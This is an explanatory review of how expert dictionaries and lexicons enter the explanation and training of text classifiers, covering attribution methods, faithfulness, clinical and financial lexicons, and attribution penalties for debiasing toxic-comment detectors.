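# Human-in-the-loop interpretability: how experts' dictionaries shape the explanations of classifiers, and what the studies have found

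## How a classifier's decisions are explained, and where an expert's dictionary can enter

Human-in-the-loop interpretability is an area of machine-learning research in which people help make a model's decisions understandable. They may supply the terms that explanations use, or read explanations and correct the model. Much of the work concerns classifiers, models that assign an input such as a comment, a hospital note or a heart recording to one of several classes. The most accurate classifiers are usually neural networks, which contain millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell the reason for a decision by reading them. Researchers therefore compute an explanation, most often a list of the words or signals that drove the decision. These lists are often unhelpful to the people who would have to act on them. A psychiatrist, for example, learns little from being told that the word "and"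 strongly influenced a decision. One remedy is to use a dictionary of terms compiled or checked by domain experts, people trained in the field where the classifier is used.

A classifier that screens posts for depression might give the sentence "I can't get out of bed and nothing is fun any more" a score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. (All scores for this sentence are made up.) A high enough score puts the post in the "depressed" class. An attribution is a number that measures how much one part of the input contributed to that score. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, sorts attribution methods into those that alter the input and measure the effect on the output, and those that use derivatives inside the network. Both kinds give post-hoc explanations, which are computed after the model has been trained.

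### Scoring the words

In the simplest method, called occlusion or leave-one-out, one deletes a word, runs the classifier again, and records how far the score falls. The attribution of word *i* is f(x) − f(x without *i*), where f(x) is the score for the whole text. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the same idea to phrases and to units inside the network. Occlusion requires one extra run per word, which You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, consider prohibitive for large models.

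Occlusion can also understate the importance of phrases that carry overlapping evidence. Suppose a classifier gives a text a score of 0.9 when it contains both "can't get out of bed" and "nothing is fun", 0.8 with only the first phrase, 0.7 with only the second, and 0.1 with neither. Deleting the first phrase lowers the score by 0.2 and deleting the second lowers it by 0.1, but deleting both lowers it by 0.8. Occlusion makes each phrase look minor because the other is nearly enough to keep the score high.

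Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed looking at many altered copies together. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), draws copies of the text with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model g, which simply adds up a fixed weight for every word present, by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

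over the copies z, with a cap on how many words may have a weight at all. The factor π(z) shrinks as a copy gets further from the original, so that near copies count for more. How fast it shrinks matters a good deal. If all four versions of the example sentence count equally, the fitted weights are 0.45 for the bed phrase and 0.35 for the fun phrase. If the version without either phrase counts for almost nothing, the weights drop to 0.2 and 0.1, the same as under occlusion. The classifier has not changed at all between those two answers.

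The best-known LIME example involves a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, and the accuracy figure did not reveal it.

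SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Add the phrases to an empty sentence one at a time and note how much each one raises the score. With the bed phrase first, it adds 0.7 and the fun phrase then adds 0.1. With the fun phrase first, it adds 0.6 and the bed phrase adds 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.45 and 0.35, which sum to exactly the 0.8 that needed explaining. For M features the general formula is

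φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) · ( f(S with i) − f(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only this one meets three conditions: the attributions account for the whole score, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. The price is the number of sets, 4,096 for a twelve-word sentence. In practice people approximate, for instance with Kernel SHAP, which is LIME's regression with π chosen so that the weights come out as SHAP values.

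Gradient methods instead work from inside the network. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how steeply the score would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. Integrated gradients, which some toxic-comment classifiers use, adds up these slopes along a path from a blank input. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) object that steepness is a weak measure of contribution, and they adapt layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to text. After the classifier has run as usual, LRP passes the final score back layer by layer. Each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each put in. A unit with relevance 0.8 that received 3 from one unit and 1 from another passes back 0.6 and 0.2. The total stays the same in every layer, apart from small numerical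 corrections. At the input layer, LRP adds up the relevance of the numbers that represent each word. A positive sum counts towards the class and a negative one against it.

LRP needs only one backward pass through the network, but its scores can depend on how the network implements a calculation. You et al. give the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If the network multiplies the first pair first, a standard LRP rule assigns the three inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last pair first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Occlusion assigns each input 24 in both cases.

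In practice, attribution methods disagree a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. Even SHAP requires a choice about what it means for a word to be "missing", and the usual options agree only when features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence rarely are.

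### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on measuring faithfulness and plausibility separately. They worry about a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

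The example sentence would be such a case for a different classifier that relied only on whether a post ended with a full stop. It could have learned this if its "depressed" training posts came from a forum where people rarely typed a final full stop, while the other posts came from an edited magazine. An explanation that highlighted "can't get out of bed" and "nothing is fun" would satisfy most clinicians, but deleting both phrases would leave the score at 0.9, and adding a full stop would lower it to 0.1.

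*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, provides two relevant measures. Sufficiency, the degree to which the explanation alone reproduces the prediction, is the score for the full text minus the score for the highlighted words alone, so a small number is good. Comprehensiveness is the score for the full text minus the score for the text without the highlighted words, so a large number is good. The full-stop classifier has perfect sufficiency because the highlighted words, like the full text, lack a full stop and score 0.9. The fault shows up only in comprehensiveness, which is zero, so a good sufficiency score is weak evidence by itself.

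DeYoung and colleagues also found that the two qualities can diverge in real models when they compared LIME with attention, the weights a network uses internally when it combines words. On five of their seven datasets, attention agreed better than LIME with the words people had marked, but LIME did better on comprehensiveness on all seven. For film reviews, attention scored 0.417 on agreement and 0.129 on comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187.

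*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) says that plausibility is usually measured by comparing the highlights with human ones or by asking people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither method can test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. Even an expert such as a cardiologist can judge only whether an explanation makes medical sense, which doesn't show whether the model works that way. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. Measuring faithfulness is still an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

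### Why experts want other words

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 467 discharge notes of patients with kidney stones to predict a long or short hospital stay, then collected LIME's top ten words for each of 20 notes. Underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your" were among the most frequent. With those filtered out, "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral" were among the most frequent. Scoring each word separately also split terms such as "chronic kidney disease".

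The filtered list is easier to read, but if the classifier used the underscores, filtering has made the explanation more plausible and less faithful. LIME may also partly explain the odd words, because it fits its linear model to broken text. Miok and colleagues made 500 altered copies of one invented note, and 86 still scored above 0.75 for a long stay, including some that were close to gibberish.

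*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a system that predicts the risk of psychosis from interview transcripts and explains its predictions using the 15 symptom domains of an existing clinical interview. Twenty-eight clinical experts rated the interpretability of different displays of SHAP values on a five-point scale. Bar charts of single words averaged 2.18, charts with one bar per symptom 3.71, and a chart with a short written summary 4.32. The gap is large, but clinicians had helped design the formats that scored higher, and the ratings concern plausibility. Because the comparison was with single words, the study also doesn't show whether a symptom list from laypeople or a machine would have done as well.

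### Curated dictionaries, learned dictionaries and rationales

"Dictionary" has two meanings in this literature. One is a curated dictionary, a set of terms, concepts or signal shapes that people have chosen or checked, each with a known meaning. A curated dictionary of words is called a lexicon. For the example sentence, a two-entry dictionary might hold *fatigue*, with phrases such as "can't get out of bed", and *loss of pleasure*, with phrases such as "nothing is fun". The sentence never mentions tiredness, so listing "can't get out of bed" under *fatigue* is already a clinical judgement. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (2022) describes other forms of expert knowledge, such as which features a person can change (the budget in a loan application, but not the applicant's age). A dictionary is closest to what that paper calls a set of expected features.

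A learned dictionary is a set of recurring patterns that an algorithm extracts from data or from a model's internal activity, for example by sparse coding. Poché and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers record the activity, extract the patterns, and then have a person or a language model label each pattern based on the texts that trigger it most strongly. Such patterns can expose something nobody thought to list. In the paper's illustrative scenario, the words highlighted for an emotion classifier look plausible even though its predictions are wrong, and the user discovers through the learned patterns that the class numbers were mixed up.

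A rationale consists of the words in one text that a person marked as the reason for its label. A clinician who marks "bed" in the example sentence has made no claim about "I bought a new bed", whereas a dictionary entry for "bed" would apply to both. Rationales are therefore specific to their context, but someone has to mark every text. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, report that marking rationales at most doubles annotation time for simple tasks, and that annotators often agree poorly about which words to mark, though usually better than chance. Domain experts did the marking in only about a quarter of the datasets they list. Expertise may improve agreement, but studies don't always test this. DeYoung and colleagues had doctors mark reports of clinical trials and expected them to agree, but never had two mark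 the same report.

### Where a dictionary can enter

The two-entry dictionary could come into the example at any of these points.

- As features. The classifier never sees the sentence, only two counts: one match for fatigue, one for loss of pleasure. Its weights on those counts are the explanation.
- As a training target. The classifier reads the whole sentence, but training penalises it when its attributions fall outside the two symptom phrases.
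- In the architecture. The network contains one unit for each symptom and computes the final score from those two units.
- In the explainer's samples. LIME drops or replaces a whole symptom phrase at a time, instead of deleting "of" and "any" at random.
- Through a person's edits. A clinician sees a high attribution on "and", strikes the word out, and a developer updates the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, describe this loop of explanation, feedback and update. In one early trial Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers remove words from the newsgroup data, and the retrained classifier generalised better after each of three rounds. *FIND* (2020), a later system for neural networks, uses LRP for its explanations.
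- As the vocabulary of the explanation. The classifier stays as it is, and the explainer adds up word attributions under each entry: fatigue 0.45, loss of pleasure 0.35.

A dictionary that enters before or during training changes the classifier itself, so a poor one can lower accuracy and a good one can raise it. A dictionary that enters only through the explainer's samples or the final vocabulary leaves every prediction unchanged, but the explanation may be unfaithful to the classifier. For example, the full-stop classifier uses only missing full stops. An explanation restricted to the terms *fatigue* and *loss of pleasure* cannot show this, because neither term can stand for a missing full stop.

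## Dictionaries as the features of the classifier

A classifier whose only inputs are dictionary counts cannot rely on a missing full stop, because the counts don't record full stops. If it is linear, it also needs no LIME or SHAP to explain it, because the counts and their weights are the whole calculation. The drawback is that it cannot use anything the dictionary's makers left out. The practical questions are how much accuracy is lost as a result and how much time people need to fill the gaps.

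### Counting matches

Jandot, Simard and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification*, took up both questions in work done mostly at Microsoft Research. They compared dictionaries with bag of words, a common representation that gives the classifier a separate feature for every word in the vocabulary. A dictionary instead gives it one feature for a whole group of related terms:

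F = log(1 + N)

where N is the number of places in the document where any term from the dictionary occurs. A post with one match for *fatigue* gets 0.69 and a post with four gets 1.61, so repetition counts for less and less.

The formula ignores which term matched, which helps when training examples are scarce. A classifier that has learned a weight for fatigue from posts containing "exhausted" will give the same weight to "worn out", even if no training post contained that phrase. But a single bad term can make the feature unreliable. Jandot and colleagues give the example of a list of months, which has to include "May" and so matches "May I help you". The explanation would then show *months* as having raised the score. This is faithful in a narrow sense, because the classifier did use that count, but *months* is the wrong name for what was counted.

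### Matching by context

Their remedy, the smoothed dictionary feature, replaces the literal match with an estimate of how likely the word at a given position is to belong to the dictionary. The estimate uses only the surrounding words.

1. From a large body of unlabelled text, the system collects places where a month occurs and places where some other word occurs. Nobody has to label anything, because the dictionary itself supplies the answers.
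2. Around each place it marks out ten windows, five on each side. The nearest window on each side holds one word, the next holds two, the next four, and so on, without overlap.
3. For each window *i*, a naive-Bayes classifier computes the log odds c(i) = log( p(in dictionary | words in window) / p(not in dictionary | words in window) ). Naive Bayes treats the words in the window as independent pieces of evidence, so it needs only counts of how often each word turns up near a month.
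4. A logistic regression combines the ten numbers into one probability, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₀ + Σ θ(i)·c(i)))). The learned weights θ can allow for windows that repeat each other's evidence.
5. If p reaches a threshold γ, the position counts as a match. The feature is again log(1 + N), with N now the number of these smoothed matches.

Jandot and colleagues ranked occurrences of "may" on pages from the Open Directory Project, a large directory of websites, by the estimated probability that the word meant the month. One in a run of month names scored 1.0000, one in the date "24 may, 1323" scored 0.0200, and one in a sentence about Huguenots assembling "in may" scored 0.0052. The verb in "as you may, or may not have noticed" scored 0.0018. They suggest that a person would put the threshold between 0.0024 and 0.0052. Genuine dates can score so low that somebody has to look at examples to choose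 a sensible threshold, and even this one is imperfect because a real "may 13" in a blog listing scored 0.0024, at the bottom of the range. For their experiments, the researchers set thresholds automatically so that the average number of matches per document stayed constant.

A smoothed feature can also match words that are not in the dictionary, if they occur in the right context. This improves coverage but makes the explanation harder to check, because a reader who sees that *fatigue* raised the score can no longer find the matching word in the list.

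The same context model can suggest new terms. It averages p over all occurrences of each word outside the dictionary and lists the words with the highest averages first. Given only January, February and March, it ranked eight of the other months at the top, followed by misspellings, abbreviations, "may", and months in German and French.

### Adding dictionaries while labelling

Jandot and colleagues call the person who builds the model the teacher. The teacher starts with one obvious dictionary, such as "music", "musician" and "musical", and labels a few documents while the system retrains in the background. Sometimes the classifier still gets a document wrong after training on its correct label, often because no feature separates it from documents of the other class. With only the first dictionary, for example, a page about piano repairs and a page about car repairs may both have a count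 of zero, and the classifier must give them the same score. More labels would not help, so the teacher has to add a dictionary or widen an existing one, then resumes labelling until the classifier and the teacher nearly always agree.

The teacher can speed up the loop in two ways. The first is to look for documents likely to confuse the classifier, including those on which it disagrees with a bag-of-words model, which has the full vocabulary and can therefore expose gaps. The second is to add a whole concept at a time, so that the piano page leads to a dictionary of musical instruments. Given "piano", "guitar", "sax" and "bass", the context model proposed "bassoon", "timpani" and "cello". It also proposed "ibanez", a brand of guitar, and the teacher decides whether a brand belongs in the dictionary.

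The researchers did the teaching themselves. They spent 2.4 hours labelling pages and building 27 dictionaries to recognise web pages about health, and 1.7 hours doing the same with 24 dictionaries for music. Labelling took more than half of that time, so building the dictionaries took about an hour for health and half an hour for music. They then trained classifiers with each kind of feature on 300 documents, half of them positive, and tested them on 140,839 pages. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive page scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

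| Features | Health, AUC (%) | Health, accuracy (%) | Music, AUC (%) | Music, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.3 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 97.7 |
| Plain dictionaries | 86.4 | 96.5 | 94.1 | 97.2 |
| Smoothed dictionaries | 95.1 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 97.4 |

Accuracy is of very little use here because only about 4% of the test pages were positive for either topic, so labeling every page negative would score 95.7%. By AUC, plain dictionaries did clearly worse than bag of words on health and slightly worse on music, while smoothed dictionaries did a little better on both.

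It is hard to say how fair the comparison was. The researchers picked the 300 training documents to suit the bag-of-words model, which put the dictionaries at a disadvantage. But unlike the bag-of-words model, the dictionaries benefited from whatever the teachers had learned in hours of reading other pages, and from smoothing that drew on a large unlabelled corpus.

The dictionary models are smaller. Even after pruning, bag of words used 6,932 weights for health and 6,999 for music, while the dictionary models used a few dozen. Each topic's dictionaries held fewer than 200 words in total, and a bag-of-words model limited to that many words did much worse. But nobody tested whether people understood the smaller models better, and Jandot and colleagues list this as an open question. The study also doesn't show what expertise adds, because the teachers were machine-learning researchers and nobody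 built a rival set of dictionaries.

### XLex: a network proposes words for an expert lexicon

Finance specialists Loughran and McDonald published a well-known lexicon in 2011 because general word lists misclassified words in company reports. As *Sentiment Analysis of Economic Text* (2024) recounts, they found that almost three-fourths of the words marked negative in the general Harvard IV-4 dictionary were not usually negative in a financial context. "Liability", for instance, is a neutral accounting term. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that dictionary methods remain popular because they are transparent and inexpensive, although language models generally beat them on benchmarks.

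The Loughran-McDonald lexicon has too few words to classify the sentiment of many short texts. Rizinski, Peshov and colleagues (2024), in *Sentiment Analysis in Finance*, tried to fill this gap with XLex (eXplainable Lexicons). XLex starts from a trained network and uses SHAP to find which words push the network toward a positive or negative classification, whereas in the Microsoft loop a person proposes a concept and the machine finds more words for it.

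The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, to label financial sentences as positive or negative. They then ran it on other financial texts, the largest set containing 9,202 sentences, and recorded the SHAP value of every word. They removed fragments of one or two letters, words missing from an English dictionary, and function words such as prepositions. Then they merged grammatical forms. In their example, "acquire", "acquired" and "acquiring" occur 18 times with SHAP values that sum to 5.33, so "acquire" gets an average of 0.30. A word that raised some scores and lowered others is assigned to the positive or negative side, whichever has the larger sum, but keeps its average for both sides.

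The finished classifier runs without the network. It adds up a score for each word, and the sign of the total decides the label. For a positive word it adds 0.3 times the word's positive average and subtracts 0.1 times its negative average, and it does the reverse for a negative word. A word in the experts' Loughran-McDonald lexicon adds or subtracts a further 0.1. "Power", with averages of 0.136 and 0.020, adds about 0.04, so a single negative word from that lexicon can cancel two such words.

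On average, the expert lexicon alone classified 29.6% of test sentences correctly, XLex 72.7%, and the two combined 74.6%. Most of this gain comes from coverage, because the expert lexicon gave no answer for about 60% of the sentences and Rizinski and colleagues counted each of those as an error. On the sentences the expert lexicon did classify, it was correct for 76.6%, XLex for 74.4%, and the combination for 79.3%. This fairer comparison suggests that the machine's words are slightly worse than the experts' but a useful addition to them. In one test sentence, XLex missed the bad news that the airline Finnair was laying off cabin crews, which the expert lexicon identified from the word "layoffs". In another, the expert lexicon misclassified a company's purchase as bad news because the price was "undisclosed", while XLex classified it correctly.

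Even these figures are probably slightly too high, since the researchers chose the multipliers by searching for the values that did best on the test sets. The test sets were also unbalanced. The combined lexicon's best result was 84.3%, on a set where 774 of 885 sentences were positive, so always answering "positive" would have scored 87.5%.

No expert checked the new words in XLex. It lists "apple" and "energy" as positive and "trump" as negative. It also lists "amp" as negative, probably a remnant of the web code for the "&" sign. It lists "abet" as positive based on a single occurrence, while Loughran and McDonald list it as negative. SHAP assigns scores to whatever the network used, including chance associations in that period's news, and XLex turns those scores into fixed rules. Few analysts would defend "apple" as a rule about finance, even though its effect on a score is easy to see.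 Rizinski and colleagues say that domain experts should review such a lexicon before it replaces the standard one, but leave that review to future work.

### Terms from language models, checked by clinicians

More recent projects ask a language model for the terms. *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models* (2025) describes the Suicide Risk Lexicon, for which GPT-4 turbo generated words and phrases for 49 known risk factors, such as hopelessness and direct self-injury. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) explain in *Text Psychometrics* that clinicians then scored how typical each term was of its risk factor, up to a maximum of 3. For example, "anorexia" is very typical of eating disorders, and "didn't eat much" is less so.

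Low and colleagues used counts from the Suicide Risk Lexicon as features in a logistic regression to detect 13 kinds of problem, such as bullying or self-harm, in conversations from Crisis Text Line, a counselling service. They judged the results against the counsellors' labels and compared them with those from LIWC, a widely used general lexicon with 117 categories. With 300 training conversations, the Suicide Risk Lexicon reached an average AUC of 80% and LIWC reached 75%. With 4,000, they reached 86% and 82%. On Reddit posts, with 4,000 training examples per topic, the Suicide Risk Lexicon reached 93%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 91% with no training examples, though much stronger models have since replaced both.

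A second test measured whether each classifier recognised the most typical terms on their own. The version of the Suicide Risk Lexicon classifier trained on 4,000 crisis conversations recognised 99% of them, but this was nearly guaranteed because the test terms came from that same lexicon. The LIWC classifier missed almost a quarter of the terms despite a respectable AUC, which suggests that a classifier can score well overall and still fail to recognise many typical terms.

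Lexicons still have the weaknesses that Jandot and colleagues were trying to fix in 2016. Low and colleagues point out that "suicide attempt" does not match "attempted suicide", and that a count for "sad" ignores the "not" in front of it. They also compared each clause of a conversation with the typical terms by similarity of meaning. This reached 82% with no training, as good as LIWC with 4,000 examples, but it is also insensitive to context. Language models handle context better. *From Sentiment to Signal* reports that clinical language models significantly outperformed a keyword lexicon on intensive-care notes, judged against annotations that took five clinicians fifteen months.

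How thoroughly people check the terms varies a lot. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* describes a suicide-risk lexicon written without a language model. Two experts separately assigned sentences from 50 chats to its categories, and their agreement was 0.811 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also rated how well its phrases fitted their categories, giving an average of 4.14 out of 5. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* describes a lexicon of social conditions that affect health. One domain expert reviewed the initial terms, and then a medical thesaurus and a search for similar phrases supplied many more. *ReLTEx* (2026), a method for adding terms to a taxonomy, has a language model do the checking as well. It accepts a term only if the model judges it acceptable, a true subtype of its parent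 term, and not redundant.

Low and colleagues did not test GPT-4 turbo's draft without the clinicians' checks, so their results cannot show what the clinicians added. *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison, but for a simple matching rule rather than a text classifier. The rule fills gaps in health records by looking for related diagnoses. For example, if a patient has no blood-sugar result but has a diabetes diagnosis, the rule treats the missing result as unhealthy.

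Clinicians wrote 20 search terms, which matched 211 of the diagnosis codes found among 1,000 patients. Without those terms in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 656 terms, which matched only 118 codes. When the researchers added the clinicians' terms to the prompt as examples, the model generated 950 terms, which matched 275 codes. Two clinicians reviewed those codes, and at least one endorsed 243, or 88%.

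In a subset of 100 patients, 413 values were missing. The clinicians' original terms filled 51 of them, the model's unaided terms 3, the terms it produced from the clinicians' examples 55, and the reviewed list 45. Trained staff who read the patients' charts had also filled 45. A higher number isn't necessarily better, because nobody knew the true values. Some of the matches the clinicians rejected came from their own original terms. For instance, "diabetes" had matched diabetes insipidus, a disorder of water balance unrelated to blood sugar.

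## Dictionaries as training targets in toxic-comment classifiers

A toxic-comment classifier can give a comment a high score merely because it mentions a group. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained one that scored "I am straight" at 0.085 and "I am gay" at 0.915, where 1 means certainly toxic. The training data were 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The word "gay" appeared too often in comments labelled toxic, so the network learned a spurious correlation between the two.

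A classifier restricted to dictionary counts could avoid this fault, but it would miss every insult outside its lists. Liu and Avci gave the network the whole comment and used a dictionary only during training. They listed words that identify groups of people, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "teenage", and penalised the network whenever one of these words received a sizeable attribution. Other researchers had addressed the fault by collecting more data, which is expensive, or by using methods that sacrificed some accuracy.

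### Integrated gradients

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each of which lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network currently is. A penalty on attributions therefore has to vary smoothly with the weights. Liu and Avci chose integrated gradients, which meets this condition. The attribution of input number *i* is

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

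where x is the comment, written as one long list of numbers, and x′ is an uninformative baseline, on which the classifier should be as unsure as possible. As α rises, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the comment. The integral is the average slope of the score along that line, and multiplying it by the distance travelled gives the attribution. As in LRP, a word's attribution is the sum over the numbers that represent it.

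The averaging matters because scores often level off. For example, a toy classifier with one input, x, might have a score of 2x up to x = 0.5 and 1 beyond that. At x = 1 the slope is zero, so a method that used only the slope at that point would attribute none of the score to the input. Along the path from 0 to 1, the slope is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1, and so is the attribution, which equals the full rise in the score.

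The attributions always add up to the score for the comment minus the score for the baseline, a property called completeness. If the baseline scores 0.5 and the comment scores 0.9, the words' attributions add up to 0.4. Liu and Avci approximated the integral with 50 steps along the line.

### Penalising the listed words

The ordinary loss for a comment is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Liu and Avci added a second term:

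loss = −log p + λ · Σ (a(i) − t(i))²

Here a(i) is the attribution of word *i*, t(i) is its target, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The target for an identity term is 0. The target for a word not on the list is its own current attribution, so the word adds nothing to the penalty.

If "gay" has an attribution of 0.8 in a comment and a target of 0, the penalty is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 before weighting. If training halves the attribution to 0.4, the penalty falls to 0.16. In a separate experiment, Liu and Avci gave a list of toxic words a target of 1. For those words, an attribution of 0.8 would bring a penalty of only 0.04.

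Liu and Avci searched values of the weight λ up to 100 million and settled on one million for the identity terms. At that setting, an attribution of just 0.001 adds 1 to the loss, more than the 0.69 that a coin-flip prediction adds in cross-entropy. In effect, they forbade the network to give these words any attribution.

### Low attributions and fairer scores

After training with the penalty, the average attribution across the test comments fell from 0.272 to 0.000 for "gay" and from 0.085 to 0.000 for "homosexual". The loss had penalised these same values, so the drop shows only that the optimisation succeeded and is not independent evidence that the classifier had become fairer. In principle, a word can have an attribution of zero and still affect the score, for instance when upward and downward slopes along the path cancel out.

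A better test uses the classifier's scores instead of its attributions. Liu and Avci filled sentence templates from earlier work with different identity terms. Whichever term is used, "Being ___ is wonderful" is harmless and "You are a moronic ___" is toxic, so a fair classifier should make the same errors for every term. The false-positive gap is the absolute difference between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, summed over all terms. If the classifier flags 10% of harmless sentences overall but 60% of those about one group, that group adds 0.5 to the gap.

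The table below compares five ways of training the same network. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic (precision) with the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags (recall), and a perfect score is 1. Accuracy is again of little use because fewer than one in ten training comments was toxic.

| Training | F1, all Wikipedia comments | F1, comments with identity terms | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
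|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .728 | .692 | .885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity terms | .739 | .704 | .850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Identity terms replaced by one marker | .607 | .528 | .930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | .752 | .697 | .952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Attribution penalty added after ordinary training | .720 | .660 | .925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Replacing every identity term with the same marker closes both gaps because the classifier can no longer distinguish the groups. But F1 fell by 0.12, probably because the terms also carry useful information. The penalty closed the gaps almost as completely without that drop in F1. With the penalty, overall F1 rose from .728 to .752, but it rose by only 0.005 on the comments that mention an identity term, where the penalty applies.

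The templates are short invented sentences, and Liu and Avci point out that they may contain the biases of the people who wrote them. They also concede that the trained classifier ignores a listed word even when someone uses it as an insult. The penalised network's internal representation of "gay" suggests that this happens because the network learned to treat the word as almost nothing. The word's nearest neighbours were swear words in the ordinary network, but in the penalised one the nearest was the blank symbol that pads short comments to a fixed length.

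Penalising attributions also slows training, because every step has to compute them. Ordinary training took 1 minute and training with the penalty took 30. Approximating the integral with 10 steps instead of 50 reduced this to 6 minutes. Adding the penalty to an already trained network took two further passes through the data, with slightly worse results.

Newer classifiers still react to identity terms. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services rely disproportionately on these terms and so flag harmless text. The services also struggle with hateful text that paraphrases a group's name or uses a new term for it, which any fixed list of terms would miss too. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) ran a template test on four recent language models. Swapping only the identity term reversed the verdict on 10.5% of hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek,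 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. The clearest pattern was a failure to recognise hate. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women, such as "I really can't stand women like you", 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups. A target of 0 for "women" would probably not fix this, because the model already reacts too little.

### Steering a network towards toxic words

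Liu and Avci also used a dictionary in the opposite way, for cases where labelled comments are scarce. They gave a list of toxic words a target attribution of 1 and trained on small fractions of the Wikipedia comments. With 1% of the data, or about 950 comments, the average attribution of "moron" rose from −0.002 to 0.044. With 5%, it rose from 0.002 to 0.462. Training again raised the attributions directly, so accuracy on unseen comments is the better measure. The penalised network was much more accurate than the ordinary one at 1% and 5%, but the advantage shrank with more data because the ordinary network learned the toxic words without the dictionary.

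Liu and Avci also compared both networks with a simple rule that calls a comment toxic if it contains any word on the list. The rule beat both networks when there was little training data, and they did better only as the training set grew. So when labels were scarcest, training with the penalty captured only part of the benefit of using the dictionary alone. A network is more useful once it outperforms the rule, but by then the dictionary adds less to its training.

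The paper describes the toxic words as "human-selected" but does not say who selected them or whether those people had relevant expertise. It also does not compare the list with another, such as one made by moderators or drawn at random.

### Penalising a word without its context

Whether words are hateful depends on their context. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) cite a New York Times sentence saying that, for many Africans, "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". Their classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, labelled it hate speech. They wanted a classifier that would not flag a sentence just because it contained "black", but would still take the word into account in a hateful sentence.

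To build their dictionary, they trained a simple linear classifier on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. From the words with the largest weights, they picked 25 that identify a group, including "muslim", "jews", "women", "white" and "homosexual". For a second dataset, from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, they kept the 10 of these words that also ranked high in a linear classifier trained on that forum. People decided only which words named groups, and they chose from words that a classifier already relied on heavily and may have misused, so the dictionary could not include groups that the data rarely mentions.

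For the attributions they used a method called sampling and occlusion, or SOC. SOC applies occlusion to a word repeatedly, each time after replacing the neighbouring words with others that a language model finds likely in that place, and averages the falls in the score:

φ(w) = average over sampled neighbours of ( s(x) − s(x without w) )

where s is the network's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". The training loss then gains a term α · Σ φ(w)², which runs over the listed words in the post. This is Liu and Avci's penalty with a target of 0 and a different measure of attribution.

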